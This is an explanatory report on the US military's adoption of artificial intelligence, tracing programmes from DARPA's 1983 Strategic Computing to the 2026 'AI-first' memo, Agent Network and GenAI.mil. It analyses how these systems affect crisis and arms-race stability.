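# US Military Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Strategic Stability

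## What does strategic stability mean, and what counts as military AI?

The United States military uses artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence, pick out targets, plan operations, handle office work and steer uncrewed weapons. Since January 2026, the stated policy of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) has been to adopt AI as fast as possible. Much of the argument over that policy concerns strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new arms in peacetime. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s with bombers and missiles in mind, and it needs some adjustment to fit AI.

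### Deterrence and the fear of surprise attack

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would end up worse off. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A large arsenal does not guarantee this capability. If an enemy can destroy the missiles on the ground, their owner must fire them early or lose them, and the enemy knows this. This is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and trucks, which are hard to find. Strategists use the term mutual vulnerability for a situation in which each side could retaliate even after the worst attack the other can mount, so neither gains by striking first.

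In the 1950s, many people thought that this condition came automatically with nuclear weapons. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, challenges this belief and lists Winston Churchill among those who held it. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how the balance might fail, and his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) illustrates the problem with a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder means to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar means to, so each has a reason to fire first even if neither wants to kill anyone.

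Schelling, an economist, built a model to test whether such fears feed on each other until one side attacks, and found that they do not when both sides are rational. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, error or a hidden preference for war, and let both sides know both numbers. If the numbers are low, each side sees that waiting is better and that the other side sees this too, so it has no reason to fear an attack beyond that fixed chance. Once either number passes a threshold (one half, in an example where winning by surprise is worth half as much as peace), both attack at once.

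The spiral returns when people are nervous, because a frightened person is more likely to pull the trigger regardless of what he has decided, and his fear alarms the other side. It can also return among calm players if their warning systems are imperfect. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and on a fixed budget its designers can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly require less evidence before it retaliates, which raises the chance that it starts a war over a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Depending on the values involved, these adjustments either level off or keep escalating.

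### How broad is the term?

Schelling's problem is the core of what strategists now call crisis stability, the absence of an incentive to attack first during a confrontation. Soviet and American experts in the Cold War generally understood it as "first strike stability", according to the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM). A related concept, arms race stability, is the absence of an incentive to build up forces in peacetime.

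Acton (2013) argues in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that these are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears that its nuclear forces are vulnerable can fire them within minutes. It can raise their alert level within hours, as the United States did at five air bases in August 1978 when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. It can move weapons over months, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that Washington had studied a first strike. It can also build more weapons over years.

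People use "strategic stability" in at least three senses, which Acton takes from the American arms control negotiator Edward Warner. The narrowest covers only crisis stability and arms race stability. The PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a chapter from a Russian research institute, uses this sense as a baseline. A wider sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest is a world in which states get along. Governments shift between these senses. In 2013 Acton found that American usage was fairly consistently narrow, while Russian officials applied the phrase to everything from missile defence to imbalances in conventional forces. Many Chinese writers doubted that the classic concept fitted China's relations with a much stronger United States.

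Acton defines the term more narrowly still. In his definition, instability arises only from the fear that an adversary will use nuclear weapons first, which excludes cases where a state uses them because it is losing a conventional war. He separates the two for practical reasons. Better warning and missiles that are harder to destroy reassure a state that fears a first strike, but they do little for one facing conventional defeat. Reducing one danger can also increase the other. Some American strategists want the ability to destroy a weaker adversary's whole arsenal so that a desperate leader cannot use nuclear threats to avoid defeat, and they accept that this gives the leader a reason to fire early. Under a broader definition, both supporters and opponents of this capability can claim to favor stability.

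The historian Francis Gavin (2026) raises deeper doubts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, arguing that Schelling's generation misread 1914 and Pearl Harbor by blaming military machinery and surprise for wars that resulted from political choices. He adds that Washington never fully accepted mutual vulnerability, because it had promised to defend West Germany with nuclear weapons and needed some edge to make the promise believable. Acton had already answered part of this critique. He argued that nobody claimed vulnerable missiles cause wars by themselves, only that no government should feel it must fire first once relations have broken down for other reasons. That seems right, and it makes stability a more modest goal than the name suggests, one consideration among several.

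Recent writers on technology have nonetheless widened the term. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls a relationship stable if the countries in it see no need to start or escalate a war except by deliberate choice. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, stress that non-nuclear weapons may now do what once took a nuclear strike, such as crippling an enemy's means of retaliation. Acton's definition already covers this, since he counts conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. The wider usage adds conventional war as such, so a relationship can be stable in the narrow sense but unstable in the wide one. Strategists describe a stability-instability paradox, in which rivals who are confident that neither will go nuclear may feel freer to fight below that level.

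### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when one side considers the consequences and chooses to escalate. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping to cripple the British economy, despite the risk of driving neutral states to the other side. An opponent can try to deter deliberate escalation by convincing the other side that it would bring them serious harm or achieve nothing.

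Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side taking it does not expect the other to see it as escalatory. In late 1950 American-led United Nations forces pushed north through Korea. Officials had considered whether this might bring China into the war and dismissed the possibility. China sent in its army, and the fighting continued into 1953. Beijing had tried to signal its intentions, but too subtly. Historians long assumed that the trigger was the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, but Chinese records later suggested that Beijing had drawn its line at the 38th parallel, far to the south. Because the side making this sort of mistake does not know that it is escalating, threats do not help prevent it, though information might.

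Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken engagement. The best-known Cold War cases are near misses. Trinkunas and Lin recount that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region, and Volk airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for war. An officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The remedies for accidental escalation are engineering and training.

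Wars seldom start by mistake. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, finds few conflicts in history that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. The miscalculation in Korea does not contradict this, since it made a war that was already under way much bigger.

### Four kinds of military AI, and the kill chain

"Artificial intelligence" is hard to define. Horowitz uses the term for machines doing tasks that people once thought required human intelligence, and he observes that once a program wins at chess or Go, people start to call it ordinary computing. Most current systems rely on machine learning, which extracts patterns from data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer had written. Parts of the nuclear weapons infrastructure have been automated since the 1960s.

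Sorting military AI by what it does helps in assessing its effects on stability. Perception systems find objects in imagery, radar returns or sound, such as a missile launcher among trees or a submarine in a noisy sea. Decision-support systems sort information and recommend targets or actions, but a person decides. Autonomous vehicles navigate and manoeuvre by themselves. US policy counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise, translate, draft and write code, and as agents they carry out a series of steps with other software. These categories overlap, since an autonomous drone needs perception to steer and a language model can serve as the front end of a targeting system.

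All four can be used in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to assessing the damage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike from before the present wave of AI. On 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber received orders to change course and strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. About four-fifths of the hour passed before the bomber received its orders.

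Finding means detecting something that may be a target, and fixing means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Tracking keeps sensors on the target, because if it is lost, staff must fix it again or even find it again. Perception AI is used mostly in these early steps, to process more video and radar imagery than analysts could watch. Decision-support software can help fix a target by merging reports from several sensors into one identification. A language model can search written intelligence for anything relevant to that identification.

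In the step that the Air Force calls "target", staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it. They estimate the harm to civilians, check the strike against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval. This step has the most requirements and can take the longest. Decision support belongs mainly here. Software can rank targets, pair them with aircraft in range and lay out options, and a language model can draft the documents. In the "engage" step, staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself at this point, so one machine performs several steps. Even without AI, an armed drone that spots its own target can find and fix it almost at once and shorten the approval process. Assessment then uses perception again, to compare images from before and after the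 strike.

The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that a faster kill chain leaves less time for coordination, which raises the risk of friendly fire, civilian deaths and wasted attacks. Speed also does not correct errors made at the start of the chain. The Baghdad strike failed to kill Saddam, and American troops captured him eight months later.

Some uses lie outside the kill chain. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe the prospect of AI-enabled systems being used in deliberations over whether to go to war.

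### Why "military AI" has no single effect

Perception bears most directly on second-strike capability. If software could track an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines continuously, that enemy would have Schelling's reason to fire early and, over the years, a reason to build more weapons. Horowitz also gives the case that such tracking would be difficult, because a launcher keeps moving while its reported position travels to the attacker, who would have to track launchers across a whole country at the same time. In a warning system, the same pattern recognition might calm a crisis by giving leaders more time to think. It might also produce a false alarm, since developers have hardly any real nuclear attacks to train it on and would have to simulate them. A classifier could still mistake Schelling's seagull for an attack, and whoever sets its threshold must trade missed attacks against false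 alarms.

The main worry with decision support is inadvertent escalation. Trinkunas and Lin point out that many radars, satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle can look like preparation for a nuclear one. A program that ranks such a radar highly as a conventional target may have no data on how the enemy would interpret its loss. An officer short of time may then accept the ranking without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

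Accidents are a major concern with autonomous weapons, because a machine may attack something that nobody in authority would have chosen, with no officer present to stop it as there was at Volk. Yet Horowitz sees a possible benefit even in uncrewed craft that carry nuclear weapons, an idea that alarms most people. A state with a small arsenal might feel more secure if it kept some of its weapons on vessels or aircraft that can stay out for months.

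Language models are harder to classify because the same model may summarise a report and help plan a campaign. Their effect on strategic stability depends largely on how directly their output informs a leader's judgement in a crisis, and on whether anyone notices fabricated facts in that output.

The effect of a military AI system on stability also depends on who uses it and when. Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, concludes that the effects of new technology may vary by technology, over time, and across countries and individual leaders. Horowitz expects many users to trust a new system too much at first and then too little, before their expectations match its performance. He also expects governments that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A more vulnerable government, such as North Korea's,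 might be tempted to run a warning program with very little human supervision, even if officials in Washington would supervise the same program closely.

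## How did the US military come to adopt AI, from 1983 to 2024?

The US military has been trying to adopt AI for more than forty years, and the same four obstacles have repeatedly slowed it. Its data were seldom in a form that software could use. Its procurement system took years to buy what companies already sold. Engineers had few reliable ways to test whether a program would work in combat. And many of the people who were supposed to use or build these programs did not trust them.

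### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky long-term research for the Pentagon, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for computers that could see, understand speech and reason. Existing military computers were too rigid, and the plan gives an example from a recent war. One side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to defeat it. Four aircraft approached together, then split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but the troops in the field couldn't program it. Even with a crash effort, engineers at home took several days to write new software and fly it out.

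DARPA's planners had high hopes for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. They expected that users could change those rules quickly when an enemy did something new. They chose three applications: a self-driving vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help a pilot handle large amounts of information, and a battle management system for the Navy's aircraft carrier groups. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped outline them, looked for projects that the technology might soon support and that would interest the armed services, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. DARPA expected the first five years to cost about $600 million.

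The planners already saw some of the dangers. They noted that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned to war, when the rules of engagement can change quickly. They also expected that defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automation, because there would be so little time to react.

By 1993 DARPA had spent an extra $1 billion on computer research and had not produced the machine intelligence it had promised. The main account of what went wrong is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. It reports that the parts of the program never worked together. Programmers could write expert systems for narrow jobs, but they could not combine different reasoning methods in one general program. Vision researchers could not find a method that reliably turned millions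 of data points into a coherent picture of a scene, and without one DARPA's autonomous vehicle could not do what the plan required.

The management was also erratic. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, believed that research was unpredictable and wanted to build general tools and see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, needed specific military products to win money from Congress. The published plan contained both ideas, and nobody reconciled them. Managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the work, staff turned over quickly, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 took up much of one director's time. Carnegie Mellon University later put a self-driving vehicle on the road using a laptop unrelated to the programme.

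DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's associate, but the Navy got two expert systems that helped with planning and analysis, and the work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded its goals. Roland and Shiman conclude that an agency doing such basic research does better to develop a broad range of capabilities and let others integrate them.

### A planning tool for the Gulf War

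The programme's best-known success was an application that was not in the 1983 plan. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, US Transportation Command had to move an army to Saudi Arabia. Its planners worked from large databases of units and cargo. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, report that creating or changing one of these databases often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. Planners could run a simulation to check whether there were enough ships and aircraft, but they might then wait days before they could change the plan.

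DART put the database, an editor and the simulation on one workstation. A planner could spot a problem on a map or graph, change the plan, run the simulation again and see within minutes whether the forces would arrive in time. Transportation Command issued its concept for the tool on 30 October 1990, and by 16 November the contractors had written a test report and a user's manual. Planners at Transportation Command and US European Command used DART that winter. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* reports that DART cut the time needed for one kind of deployment plan from four days to hours.

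Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites a US Department of Commerce report that DART alone paid back everything the government had invested in AI research over 30 years. Roland and Shiman repeat a smaller claim, that DART justified only the AI spending of Strategic Computing. Tate, who worked in the same field, gives no figures. It is also hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to AI, because the improvements that Berliner and colleagues list are mostly modern workstations, a relational database and a graphical interface. Businesses and universities already had these, and the developers wrote that military planners lacked them mainly because of the usual delays in defence procurement.

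DART had advantages that the self-driving vehicle lacked. Its users had an urgent problem and kept telling the developers what to change. Simulations exposed bad plans before anyone loaded a ship, so planners could learn to trust the tool at little risk. The developers also foresaw that once planners could look at their records easily, they might find that the records needed to be more accurate and consistent. DARPA and the Air Force kept funding such research through the 1990s, and BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997) counts a tool for planning air campaigns among DART's successors.

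### The Third Offset

In 1991 American precision weapons shattered Iraqi formations built on the Soviet model, and other governments studied how it was done. While the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, Russia and China acquired long-range missiles, along with better air defences, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons. This was a particular problem for American forces, which usually have to cross an ocean to fight. *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015) set out the Pentagon's view that its technological edge was steadily eroding. Robert Work was the deputy secretary of defense, and Jean-Paul Palomeros was a French general who held a senior NATO command.

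The Pentagon's response became known as the Third Offset Strategy. An offset makes up for an enemy's larger forces without matching them in size. In the early 1950s President Eisenhower estimated that holding off 175 Soviet divisions would take 92 American and allied ones, which neither the United States nor a ruined Europe could afford, so he relied on nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had built up its own nuclear forces, and the American nuclear threat was no longer credible. The United States then developed conventional weapons accurate enough to stop Soviet tank armies far behind the front. Work credits this second offset with deterring Moscow, citing a 1984 Soviet judgement that such weapons could match the effects of tactical nuclear ones. That judgement shows that the weapons impressed Soviet generals, but not that the Soviet Union would have attacked without them.

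Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the new effort on 15 November 2014. FitzGerald and Brimley (2014), in *Press Note*, date its preparation from Work's confirmation as deputy secretary that year, and Work became its main advocate. By 2016 he had settled on AI and autonomy as its core technologies, as he explained in Brussels. Work, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, describes a "battle network" with three parts: sensors, a command system that decides what to do, and forces that do it. Britain had one in 1940, when radar and lookouts reported to underground command posts, which sent fighters against German bombers by telephone. Work wanted AI in all three parts, to help people and not to decide independently on the use of lethal force. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation for the force of the future* lists his five areas of focus:

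- machines that learn
- collaboration between people and machines
- equipment that assists soldiers physically, such as exoskeletons
- teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles
- better autonomous weapons

Work also warned that if the American lead disappeared, deterrence would weaken and crises would become less stable. But helping American forces find and strike targets faster could give a rival the reason to fire early that Schelling described.

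The new strategy also depended on companies that did not usually work for the military. Government laboratories had developed stealth aircraft and precision weapons, but AI came from the commercial sector. Hagel acknowledged that the Pentagon did not dominate the technologies it wanted, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). Rivals could buy or copy the same technology, so Work hoped only that the United States would stay ahead of these "fast followers". A critic writing for NDU Press (2018), the Pentagon's own university press, doubted that AI and autonomy would give the country an enduring advantage. The strategy may have mattered more within the Pentagon. A contributor to a retrospective in Small Wars Journal (2025) remembers it chiefly as Work's way of making an unfocused department concentrate on China and Russia.

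### Project Maven and Google

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work's most lasting step was a two-page memorandum of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). American drones over Iraq and Syria recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so he assigned a small team to use computer vision to pick out objects in that video for the campaign against Islamic State.

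Machine learning had by then replaced the handwritten rules of the 1980s, and data had become the main bottleneck. People had to label what footage showed before software could learn to recognise the same things in new footage. So Work made data labelling the team's first job, ahead of finding computing power. He also told the team to fit the software into existing military systems in 90-day "sprints" and to report to him every month, which kept it off the usual procurement timetable. The team began with 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense, and faced millions of hours of video.

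Project Maven started with six people, and by the end of 2017 its software was in use against Islamic State. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called this success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from intelligence users. Praise is weaker evidence than a measured error rate, but Maven did reach the battlefield quickly, when most defence programmes take years or decades. Like DART, it did one tedious job for people who badly needed help, and analysts could still look at the video themselves.

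Maven faced distrust from engineers at Google, which was helping with the project's image recognition. Few Google employees knew about the work until the press reported it in March 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter demanding that the company leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google's managers answered that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The objectors rejected this distinction, with some justification, because finding and identifying objects are the first steps of the kill chain, regardless of who carries out the later ones. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

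Other companies took over Maven, which has since grown into a system that helps military staff choose targets. But the Pentagon had learned that a supplier could withdraw because its employees objected, a risk it had seldom faced with traditional arms manufacturers.

### New offices and written principles

The Pentagon wanted AI throughout the armed forces, not only in Maven. In June 2018 it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and it soon put Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who had overseen Maven, in charge. The centre began with fairly uncontroversial work, such as predicting when helicopter parts would fail and mapping wildfires from the air. It had little power over the Army, Navy and Air Force, which held most of the money and data. RAND researchers who assessed the Defense Department in 2019 found that the centre lacked the authority to carry out its role, and that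 methods for testing AI were nowhere near good enough to assure the safety of critical systems. Congress later had the centre report directly to the deputy secretary and gave it limited power to make its own purchases.

The Google dispute had meanwhile made it more urgent for the Pentagon to explain what it would and would not do with AI. A board of outside advisers, drawn largely from technology companies and universities, consulted for 15 months and proposed five principles. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020:

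- *Responsible:* people exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- *Equitable:* the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable:* staff understand the technology well enough, and its data sources, design and documentation are open to audit.
- *Reliable:* each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
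- *Governable:* a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

These principles cover both weapons and office software, whereas Directive 3000.09, from 2012, deals specifically with autonomy in weapons. The principles call for "appropriate" judgement, but nobody defined how much that was. They also promise that each system will be tested, but the value of that promise depends on the tests available. The requirement for well-defined uses has also become harder to meet, because it suits a program that recognises 38 kinds of object much better than a language model that can be asked to do almost any task.

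The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, was more worried about delay. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, with Work as vice-chair. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it within a decade. They wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and called for much higher spending on research, better digital infrastructure and more technical staff. They opposed a global treaty against autonomous weapons because they saw no way to verify one and doubted that Russia or China would comply. They also urged the United States to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

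The Pentagon reorganised again in 2022, merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with its data office and a team of software specialists to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The department had recognised that it could not do much with AI until its data were in order, since the services kept their records in separate systems that often could not exchange them. Buying AI was still a problem. In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had no department-wide guidance for acquiring it.

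### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks tried to show that the Pentagon could move faster by announcing Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. China had more ships, missiles and troops near Taiwan than the United States could bring there, and Hicks wanted to counter them with large numbers of small drones on land, at sea and in the air. The Belfer Center describes Replicator as a "pathfinder" for producing useful equipment quickly and in quantity, so the program tested the procurement system as much as the drones.

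By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received hundreds of drones. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) takes this figure from one former defence official, and several current and former officials gave similar accounts in DefenseScoop's *DOD Replicator drone tech transition fielding questions linger* (2025). The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so outsiders cannot tell how far the programme fell short. Its defenders told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract and that some drones had gone to troops for use beyond exercises. This is quick by the standards of American procurement but well short of what Hicks promised, since commanders cannot yet use the drones that are still on contract.

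Replicator also passed to new officials before it was finished. Hicks's department announced a second phase in September 2024 to buy defences against small drones. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved that phase's resources to a new joint task force, the Congressional Research Service reports, and the first purchase followed in January 2026. The original drones went to a new group under US Special Operations Command. Strategic Computing had suffered from the same kind of turnover.

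### The 2024 memorandum

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raised new questions, because soldiers, spies and clerks could all use general-purpose language models. President Biden addressed these questions in National Security Memorandum 25, signed on 24 October 2024. He wanted national security agencies to make much more use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. He ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to form a working group on the obstacles to buying AI. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for companies willing to have their models tested before release.

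A framework that accompanied the memorandum barred the agencies from certain uses of AI, in several cases to protect civil liberties. Officials could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Analysts could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they gave readers sufficient warning.

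Two of the prohibitions directly concerned war. The first barred commanders from using AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would harm unless the AI had been rigorously tested and trained people oversaw its use. The second was closer to an outright ban and barred agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It did not bar AI from the warning systems and intelligence analysis that inform such a decision, provided that people stayed involved. For other high-impact uses, the framework required risk assessments and testing, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements if, for instance, they would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The Trump administration has since replaced Biden's memorandum with its own.

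## What is the Pentagon building and buying now?

Most of what the Pentagon is now doing with AI follows from a six-page memorandum to senior leaders and commanders that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wants an "AI-first" force and set deadlines of days or months for removing obstacles that had lasted forty years. Hundreds of thousands of people now use one product of this policy almost every day. Much of the rest is prototypes, contracts and plans, though officials tend to describe all of these as "launched".

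### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. Under the old procurement timetable, a model could be years out of date before the forces used it.

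He also made it harder for offices to withhold data. CDAO can now direct the release of any department data to cleared staff with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering.

The same under secretary runs a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the department's own rules. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes limits on data sharing, the security approvals that software needs before it runs on military networks, contracting rules, and testing and certification. Waiving a test gets software to its users sooner, but without the evidence the test would have provided about whether it works.

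In the same memo, Hegseth told his subordinates to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue what its designers and users intend. The memo does not define the word, and Hegseth may have meant agreement among offices, since the passage is about the speed of a large organisation. If he meant the technical sense, which danger is greater depends on the task. A model that misunderstands an instruction while filling in a travel form wastes a few minutes, but a planning agent with the same fault could give a commander a bad option in a crisis.

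The memo gives commanders strong reasons to adopt AI. Funding for AI tools will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth promised in a speech to introduce measures of "deployment velocity" within 30 days and to take "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Officials can count users easily, but measuring a tool's effect on a mission is harder because they need to know how the staff would have done without it.

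### Seven projects and a six-month deadline

Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should work. Each has a single leader who reports progress to the deputy secretary every month. Each project's future users had to give a first demonstration of it within six months, by 9 July 2026.

| Project | Purpose | Public signs of progress by the deadline |
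|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, by pairing elite units with technology companies | A four-drone demonstration in January; a larger event planned for June |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain | Official unveiling on 25 June |
| Ender's Foundry | Build better simulations for developing tactics | Description of aims |
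| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, not years | Description of aims |
| Project Grant | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Description of aims |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading commercial models at all classification levels | In use since December 2025, for unclassified work |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for office work quickly and securely | Description of aims |

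GenAI.mil met Hegseth's deadline. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced its opening on 9 December, a month before his memo. It is less clear whether the other projects met the deadline. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, told a House subcommittee on 14 May that his office had launched all seven projects. Yet Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), from the same month, describes only GenAI.mil as already rolled out. Stanley probably used "launched" to mean that work had begun.

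Agent Network came next. MeriTalk dates its unveiling to 25 June, two weeks before the deadline. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply technology for it. The Department of War says that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that testing will continue through development and fielding. It reports no trial results, so the announcement shows that the project existed and had intended users, but not that the agents performed well.

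Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) casts doubt on whether current agents can do the job. It cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues from a theorem in computer science that some problems need more computing steps than others, however clever the method. Language models apply the same fixed procedure to easy and hard problems, so he concludes that they cannot do some tasks. The argument is strongest against a model that has to answer at once. An agent can take many steps and run other programs, so it can use more computation on a hard problem. For a commander, a more practical question is whether the intelligence the agents scan is accurate and up to date.

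For Swarm Forge, CDAO asked companies to bring small drones of different types that could work together without a fixed script. CDAO said it did this because the United States "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robots in large, coordinated numbers. DefenseScoop (2026) reported plans for a June demonstration. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists AeroVironment, Anduril and Lockheed Martin among the companies chosen.

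In an earlier test in January, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent just four drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. Officials called it the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil. Ukraine, which Stanley presents as the model, now produces millions of drones a year.

The other four projects may have met the deadline in private, since Stanley offered to brief members of Congress on each. He told the subcommittee that Ender's Foundry would use data from live exercises and that DARPA was a partner. He also said that Open Arsenal and Project Grant would remove barriers between data held under Title 10 of US law, which governs the armed forces, and Title 50, which covers intelligence.

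Project Grant is the most directly relevant to strategic stability, but officials have explained it the least. The memo's phrase "dynamic pressure" might mean continually changing deployments and exercises in response to what an adversary does. If so, the United States would send a rival signals more often, and the rival could misread them, as both sides did in Korea in 1950. The memo also says the project will produce "interpretable results", which may mean evidence of how the adversary responds. That evidence could help American officials notice a misreading sooner.

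### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website where military personnel, civilian employees and contractors use commercial language models. It opened with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over contract terms prevented this.

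The uses are mostly ordinary. The Pentagon wants ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use it for repeated tasks such as travel forms. Stanley gives two weightier examples: agents that search the US Code for legislative requirements, and agents that offer guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer could matter much more than one about travel expenses.

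Officials have published several counts of everyone who has ever used GenAI.mil. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports one million unique users after two months. Stanley put the total at more than 1.2 million in May, and the Department of Defense put it at more than 1.6 million in late June. By 22 September it was 1.7 million out of about three million personnel, according to James Mazol, a senior research official quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Mazol said about half a million people seem to use generative AI almost every day.

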